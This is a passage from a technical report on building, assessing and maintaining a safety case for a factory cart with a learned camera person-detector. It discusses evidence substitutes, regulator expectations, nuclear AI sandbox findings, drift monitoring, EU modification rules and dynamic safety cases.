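A trial is a poor way to measure rare misses but a much better way to check the assumptions behind the calculation. If someone leans into the aisle once every two years, a six-month trial with one cart has only about a 22 per cent chance of including the event. But if three people lean into the aisle in the first month, the estimate of once every two years is almost certainly wrong, and the maker has to recalculate the acceptable miss rate before the detector takes on any safety function.

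Once the detector is used to stop the cart, the attendant stays, with an emergency stop button. The maker should treat each press of the button as a possible failure and work out whether the cart would have stopped without help. Otherwise an alert attendant could make a poor detector look safe.

### Replacing the evidence that written software provides

Even with all these tests, the evidence for a learned component differs from the evidence for ordinary safety software. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, examine the gaps engineers would have to close for AI-based systems to reach integrity comparable to that of conventional ones. They look for the causes of uncertainty in the safety argument and propose extensions to conventional methods. They claim only that these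 extensions, combined in one framework, may partly reduce the gaps.

The table applies this idea to the AGV. The entries are illustrations and not Burton and colleagues' own list.

| Evidence for written software | Why it does not transfer | Possible substitute | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete written specification | Nobody can write down every appearance of a person | Data requirements and labelling rules | Nobody may notice a missing kind of person |
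| Code review | The model's internal numbers have no readable meaning | Review of the images, labels, training log and known errors | Reviewers may not find the cause of a miss |
| Branch coverage | One image can exercise almost all the code | Coverage of people, postures, lighting and backgrounds | The list of conditions may be incomplete |
| Tests just inside and outside a limit | The model has no written limit to test | Dimming or blurring images until detection fails | The tests cover only the chosen disturbances |
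| Tracing each requirement to lines of code | No line of code deals with kneeling | Tracing each requirement to images and test results | The images may not have taught the model what the maker intended |
| Retesting only the part that changed | Retraining can change the response to any image | Repeating the full set of tests | Cost, and developers who come to know the test images |

None of the substitutes is as strong as the original, because even someone who reviews 100,000 images learns only what the developers showed the model, not how it will respond to a new scene. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the staged approaches, and the maker should use the other evidence mainly to decide which approaches to stage.

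The last row is likely to cause the most trouble in practice. If the maker retrains the detector with more pictures of kneeling workers, it may get worse at finding people who lean over a bench, and the 1,500 approaches no longer support the claim. The maker can retest less often by releasing improvements together once a year. It should also keep some volunteers and test images away from the developers, so that it can test the next version on people and images that weren't used to develop it.

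## Having the safety case judged and keeping it valid in use

An assessor has to judge the AGV from the documents and the cart alone, without the maker's knowledge of why it chose each test. In the European Union, a notified body may examine the detector before the maker sells it. HSE does not approve factory carts in advance, so a British inspector is more likely to read the safety case after an accident or a complaint. Both have to decide whether the documents accurately describe the cart and the factory.

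### The questions an assessor should ask

Six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they expect from makers of autonomous robots at a workshop in Manchester on 2 September 2024. HSE and ONR took part, along with bodies for railways, shipping, aviation and the environment. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers without saying who gave them, so readers can't tell which came from HSE. The workshop was about inspection robots, such as one that patrols a railway looking for landslips, but most of the answers apply equally to the AGV.

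Participants wanted makers to start the safety case early in the design, cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They expected evidence that the maker had compared several designs, that the safety system works independently of the AI, and that human operators can intervene when needed. They also wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's job. They set no pass criteria, so an assessor must turn these expectations into questions about a particular machine. The table lists such questions for the AGV and the dim aisle.

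| Question | Answer that should fail | Answer that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the cart need a learned detector? | AI makes the cart more flexible | People at one bench can lean into the aisle where both scanners miss them; the maker priced a fixed light curtain and another route, and recorded why it rejected them |
| What does the case assume about the factory? | Normal indoor conditions | At least 50 lux in the aisle, with a sensor that stops the cart at 60 |
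| Do the tests match the hazard? | The detector found 99.9 per cent of people in 200,000 images | Ten people in five postures made 1,500 approaches at this bench without a miss |
| Can the AI prevent a stop? | The software passed all its tests | An engineer made the AI controller demand full speed, and each scanner still stopped the cart |
| What happens when something breaks? | The cart enters a safe mode | Testers cut the power at full speed on the steepest slope; the cart stopped in a measured distance and kept its load |
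| Who steps in if the cart goes wrong? | A trained supervisor watches it | The cart stops itself, and someone standing beside it decides whether to restart it |
| How might people misuse it? | The instructions forbid riding | A weight sensor stops the cart from moving with a rider, and staff tried to defeat it |
| What would make you withdraw it? | Any serious safety concern | A check in which the detector first reports a dummy at less than 5 metres; the shift manager can stop the fleet |

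An assessor should check even a good answer against the evidence, for example by choosing some of the 1,500 approaches at random and asking for the recordings. If one recording in ten contradicts the test report, a sample of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such recording, and a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance.

### Whether to accept a failure rate for the detector

The AGV's case relies on the claim that the detector misses at most one person in 500. Some assessors may refuse to accept any such figure for a trained model. British nuclear specialists reached that position in a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work through a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. ONR ran this sandbox with the Environment Agency, and *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (ONR, 2023) describes it as the world's first in nuclear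 regulation.

One of the pilot's two test cases was a robotic glovebox, a sealed container in which robot arms handle radioactive material. ONR and the Environment Agency's final report on the pilot, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, says participants concluded that nobody could yet justify a failure rate for the AI part of a system. They noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level (SIL) had failed, and feared that reliability figures would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have significant consequences, the report recommends assuming that the AI component fails every time, which means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1. The designer then has to make the rest of the system safe, for example with a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert.

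This rule would invalidate the bench calculation. The two scanners together miss someone about once in 2,000 years, and the detector is supposed to reduce that to once in a million years. With a PFD of 1 for the detector, the accident rate stays at one in 2,000 years, which is 500 times the target. The maker would have to protect the bench in another way, perhaps with a light curtain along its edge that stops the cart when someone leans across.

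The rule is probably too strict for a cart. It gives a detector with 1,500 clean approaches the same credit as one that nobody has tested, so developers gain no credit for improving a detector. An accident with the AGV would normally injure one person, whereas a breached glovebox could contaminate a building. ONR and the Environment Agency present the rule as a cautious approach until better techniques exist, not as a formal regulatory position.

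ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second nuclear sandbox, in which HSE took part, that did use a numerical target. The proposal was for AI to screen X-ray images of welds and find 90 per cent of the serious defects, at 95 per cent confidence. This is already the industry standard, and finding 29 defects out of 29 would meet it. It is a much weaker claim than one miss in 500. A human radiographer would also review every image the AI flagged and a sample of those it cleared.

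An assessor could reasonably accept the AGV's figure for this aisle and these light levels, but should still ask what the accident rate would be if the detector never worked. That rate is 500 times the target, so the maker needs a very good reason for not fitting the light curtain.

### What the glovebox team learned

Engineers at the UK Atomic Energy Authority used SACE to write a safety case for an AI-driven glovebox, as material for the first sandbox. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes the work. The glovebox and its two robot arms were real, but the team imagined the AI that identified, cut, cleaned and packed the samples. The project was about 40 per cent complete and the team had finished only two of the SACE stages, so its experience covers finding hazards much better than completing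 an argument. Two of the six authors work at York, where researchers developed SACE.

The team found it useful to compare the actual contents of the box with the AI's representation of them. This revealed specific hazards, such as an arm carrying an object into the frame that supports it, or grasping radioactive material with the wrong gripper attached. The team turned each hazard into a requirement. Describing the operating conditions in detail also revealed possible failures outside the AI that nobody had discussed before.

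SACE was less clear about how to tell when the work was complete. It calls for validation of each stage's results but gives no method, so the team relied on peer review. The AGV's maker would have the same difficulty, and reviewers from the same company may well overlook the same things as the people whose work they check.

The guidance also assumes that the team has not yet chosen the hardware. Mulvana and colleagues conclude that a team cannot apply SACE after building the system, but their own hardware imposed limits from the start, and they wanted to use those limits to rule out irrelevant scenarios. Most cart makers also begin with an existing platform. They can sensibly use what they know about it to shorten the list of scenarios, provided they are willing to change the platform if the analysis shows they should.

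The full list of scenarios proved too long, and the team changed its approach in three ways:

- It analysed only four tasks: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects.
- It rated the severity of each outcome, to separate injuries from inconveniences.
- It left equipment failures to a separate failure analysis.

A research project can leave tasks out of its analysis, but the maker of a cart on sale must either analyse every task the cart can do or remove the cart's ability to do it. For example, the cart should have no tow hook if nobody has analysed towing.

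The team expects a safety case for AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first, which is a heavy burden for a small company. It also found that pre-programmed automation could easily handle many of the decisions it had planned to give to the AI. This may be the most valuable result for the AGV's maker, which would no longer have to justify leaving those decisions to the AI.

### How safety cases go wrong

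Safety cases can fail because the people writing them argue towards a fixed conclusion. The writer usually works for the company that wants to sell the machine, and writes "the cart is safe" before anyone has collected the evidence. The best-known British example is the safety case for the RAF Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that those who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

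Careful people feel this pressure too. Mulvana and colleagues wrote that their project's success depended on easing the concerns of regulators, industry and the public, although they also reported that AI can make a sound system less safe. The AGV's maker can appoint a reviewer who does not answer to the project manager and whose job is to find reasons the cart is unsafe. Before testing starts, it can also write down which results would stop the launch. These steps catch errors that the reviewer knows enough to recognise, but the company still has an interest in the outcome, and a reviewer who has never seen the night shift will probably miss the same hazards as the author.

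Paper compliance is a related fault, in which the documents satisfy a checklist but nobody uses them. An assessor can test for it by asking the night-shift manager what happens when the aisle gets too dark. If the manager has never heard of the 60 lux limit, the safety case is not controlling the risk. A two-page summary for the people who run the cart would help, with the detailed evidence kept elsewhere. But a manager who is short of carts may ignore the summary, so a sensor that stops the cart at 60 lux is a much stronger remedy.

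Evidence can also be sound but irrelevant to the claim. In the weld project, the developers trained and tested their models only on pictures of defects, not normal welds. Such a test can measure how many defects a model finds, but not how many good welds it would reject. A similar mismatch for the AGV would be using tests of standing workers to support a claim about people leaning over a bench. The author can guard against this by completing this sentence for every piece of evidence: "If the claim were false, this test would have shown it because…" This exposes most mismatches, but it cannot reveal a posture or type of clothing that nobody thought to include in the claim.

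### Blame passed to a supervisor who could not have acted

A safety case may name a human supervisor as the final safeguard without showing that the supervisor could prevent an accident. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, call such a supervisor a liability sink, because the supervisor may be blamed for an AI output they did not create and might not have been able to correct. Alternatively, nobody might be held responsible, because many people collected the data, trained the model and approved the design.

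One proposed method uses a diagram that engineers draw twice. The first version shows who is supposed to do what, and the second shows what happens if someone does a task late, badly or not at all. An AI system can appear in the diagram as a cause, but only people and organisations can be answerable, meaning that others can fairly ask them to justify what they did.

Their main example is the Uber crash in Arizona. The car had limited ability to brake by itself and relied on the safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late. The diagram also shows that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, failed to monitor whether its drivers were paying attention, and built a system that warned the driver late. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was not purely a liability sink, since she might have avoided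 the crash if she had been watching the road, but the company's decisions had made it more likely that an ordinary lapse of attention would kill someone.

The AGV's remote supervisor needs two seconds to react, so the second diagram would show a late intervention whenever the warning came one second before a collision. The maker should then use an automatic stop for this task. The first nuclear sandbox similarly concluded that the system should put itself into a safe state and then give the operator enough time to decide what to do.

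The diagram helps only if the company acts on it, and it does not determine who is legally liable. Ryan and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real safety case. Still, the maker can apply the method's central test in a few minutes by asking whether each person named as a safeguard has the information, the time and the authority to stop the cart.

### What to log and which measures warn of drift

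Once the cart is in service, its log should record more than the detector's output and the cart's speed and braking, which are the minimum an investigator would need after an accident. It should also record the model version, the light level, the distance at which the detector first reported each person, and who restarted the cart after a stop. Many detectors also produce a confidence score. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, warns that this score is at best an approximation and that nobody should treat it as a probability. A score of 0.98 does not mean a 2 per cent chance of error, though a falling average might still be a useful warning.

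Accidents are too rare to reveal drift in the detector's performance. At the bench, the detector should fail to report someone about once in 1,000 years. Even if it became ten times worse, it would miss someone only about once a century. The maker therefore needs measures that change much sooner. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | What a change might mean | When to act |
|---|---|---|
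| Distance at which the detector first reports a dummy leaning over the bench, checked every morning | Dirty lens, dimmer lamps or a software fault | Weekly average below 6.3 metres: investigate. Any run below 5 metres: stop using the aisle |
| Light level in the aisle | Ageing lamps | 70 lux: replace the lamps. 60 lux: the cart stops |
| People the scanners stop for whom the camera did not report | Detector getting worse, or people dressing or moving differently | Second case in three months |
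| People leaning into the aisle | The estimate of once in two years is wrong | Second case in a year |
| Needless stops per shift | New objects or reflections, which may tempt staff to bypass the detector | Twice the usual number |

The morning check works well because it records a distance rather than just a pass or fail. Suppose the detector normally detects the dummy at 7 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres between runs. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of only about 0.22 metres, so a drop in that average to 6.3 metres is very unlikely to be chance. The maker would learn of the problem while the detector still met its 5-metre requirement.

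The comparison between camera and scanners takes longer to reveal that the detector has deteriorated. If people step into the cart's path 250 times a year and the detector goes from missing one in 500 to missing one in 50, it has a 72 per cent chance of missing at least one of them in the next three months. The comparison is still worth recording because it involves real people in their own clothes, whereas the dummy always wears the same overalls.

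An anomaly detector is a poor substitute for these measures. Adelard advises against relying heavily on one to recognise unfamiliar images, because the detector also depends on the training data.

### Which changes need a new assessment

According to ONR's 2026 report, not every change requires complete revalidation, and the owner should have a proportionate way to decide what to repeat. Adelard warns that the effects of retraining are unpredictable, which leaves little scope for repeating only some of the tests. The maker should therefore repeat all the detector tests after any change to the model, and do less retesting only when other parts change.

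European law has its own test, which determines when somebody who alters a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- someone makes it after the machine has reached the market or entered service;
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
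- it makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business has to assess the machine's conformity and declare that it complies. The table shows how the test applies to the AGV.

| Change | What to repeat | Substantial modification? |
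|---|---|---|
| Maker releases a retrained detector, as planned | All detector tests | No, because the maker planned it |
| Employer raises the speed limit beyond the maker's maximum and connects another scanner to the safety controller | Braking, scanner and detector tests | Probably, which makes the employer the manufacturer |
| Integrator replaces the detector with its own | All detector tests | Only if it increases risk and makes new protection necessary |
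| Employer buys new uniforms | Approaches in the new clothing | No, because the cart has not changed |
| Technician fits identical brake pads | Braking tests | No |
| Employer moves the cart to another factory | Hazard analysis and tests for the new site | Not by itself |

The legal test is a poor guide to safety, because new uniforms could affect the detector far more than rewiring a scanner would. The employer's duty to review its risk assessment covers part of this gap, but only if someone realises that clothing affects the detector. If the machine moves to another site, ONR and the Environment Agency recommend assuming that the existing training data is inadequate until someone shows otherwise.

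A maker could also abuse the words "foresee or plan" by announcing in advance that it may update the model at any time. A credible plan would specify what the maker may change, which tests the new version must pass, and what the maker will do if a test fails. If a notified body has issued a type-examination certificate for the detector, the maker must also tell that body about any change that could affect conformity and get its approval.

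### How to release a retrained model

Two versions of a detector can have the same miss rate and miss different people. A maker that compares only the averages might replace a detector that struggles with dark overalls with one that struggles with people who kneel, and staff who had learned to be careful in one situation would be caught out in another. A safer release has five steps:

1. Freeze the new version and record which images and settings produced it. The first sandbox recommended locking the algorithm in this way, and considered continuously learning systems unlikely to be justifiable for safety.
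2. Repeat the staged approaches, with some people the developers have never used.
3. List every person and posture that the old version found and the new one missed, and decide whether each loss is acceptable.
4. Run the new version in shadow mode on one cart, on the actual site, while the old version keeps its safety function.
5. Release it to a few carts before the rest, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

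A supplier's unannounced update would bypass all five steps, which is another reason to forbid them in the contract. ONR points out that the owner of a nuclear site remains legally accountable even if a contractor manages the system, and that supply arrangements must make updates traceable.

### Can scheduled reviews and triggers miss a growing risk?

Chambers argues that traditional reassessment, whether at fixed intervals or after a trigger, can miss some risks that change over time in AI-controlled systems. The presentation includes no data to support this and does not identify the risks. On another slide, Chambers recommends moving from one-time assessments to "trigger" based management, and so evidently considers triggers useful but not sufficient.

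Scheduled reviews can leave a problem unnoticed for months. If the employer reviews the cart every January and the cleaning contractor switches to different overalls in February, the detector could work badly for 11 months before anyone checks it again.

Several small changes can also combine to take a machine outside its tested conditions without any of them reaching its trigger limit. Suppose the cart stops if the light falls below 60 lux, and a technician replaces the lens cover once it lets through less than 80 per cent of the light. If the lamps fade to 61 lux and the cover to 81 per cent, neither trigger operates. But the camera receives only as much light as it would through a clean cover at 49 lux, which is darker than any condition in the tests.

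The morning check with the dummy would probably detect this, since it measures the combined effect of lamps, lens and model. Chambers's criticism therefore applies more to triggers based on individual causes than to one based on the whole cart's performance. Even that trigger has limits, because a dummy beside one bench doesn't test whether the cart would detect someone kneeling at the other end of the cell, and because the danger can grow while the detector stays the same, for example if a new production schedule brings more people into the aisle. The employer also needs scheduled reviews to look for changes that nobody is measuring.

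### Continuously updated safety cases

Some researchers want to go further and connect the safety case directly to data from the machine. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli set out this idea in 2015 as the dynamic safety case, in which a claim loses support as soon as measurements from operation contradict it. For the AGV, a bad result in the morning check would automatically mark the claim about the dim aisle as unsupported.

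Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a version for robots that also controls what the machine may do. The approved states of the robot and its surroundings form a region. They define compliance as the distance from the present state to the nearest point in that region, so it is zero while the robot stays inside. They measure this distance through changes in the model, the robot's abilities, its performance at work, and its surroundings.

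The response depends on the kind of change. A collision or a sudden move into an unapproved area immediately triggers a safe stopping procedure, and a severe loss of one ability leads to limits on what the robot may do. If several parts fail together and deteriorate badly and quickly, the robot is restricted, then retested and, if necessary, suspended. Gradual change in the surroundings leads to a new certification, because the old evidence may no longer apply even if the robot works exactly as before.

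Several of Eide and Holt's ideas would suit the AGV. They base a robot's limits on its worst confirmed result instead of its average, so good daytime results cannot hide a failure at night. A bad reading counts only once someone has repeated it or ruled out a measurement error, so one faulty sensor cannot restrict the robot permanently. The limits tighten automatically, but a person must decide to relax them. The procedure also avoids stopping a robot abruptly when that would be dangerous, for example while it is lifting a patient.

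There are strong reasons not to adopt the whole system. Eide and Holt have not tested it on real or simulated data, give no thresholds, and acknowledge that they have not fully defined the distance the system depends on. Their company develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so it could benefit if regulators asked for this kind of monitoring. The monitoring software would also need its own safety argument, since an attacker could use it to stop every cart or hide a real fault. Eide and Holt leave open whether the software would need a SIL or performance level.

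Constant measurement also produces false alarms. A cart that runs 4,000 hours a year and checks one measure every second makes 14.4 million checks a year. Even if only one check in a million gave a false alarm, there would be about 14 false alarms a year for each measure, and staff who repeatedly investigate alarms without finding a fault will probably start to ignore them.

The rule for changing surroundings has a more serious weakness. If the aisle slowly becomes darker than any tested condition, ARC-2 calls for a certification review without restricting the AGV. The AGV could keep running past the bench for weeks on evidence that no longer applies. Its maker should slow the AGV or close the aisle before starting the review.

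For a single cart in a known building, most of the benefit of a live safety case would come from a light sensor, a morning check and a short list of changes that need new tests, at a small fraction of the cost. A live safety case is more worthwhile for a company with hundreds of carts on dozens of sites, where nobody can walk down every aisle and a fault found at one factory may already be present at the others.
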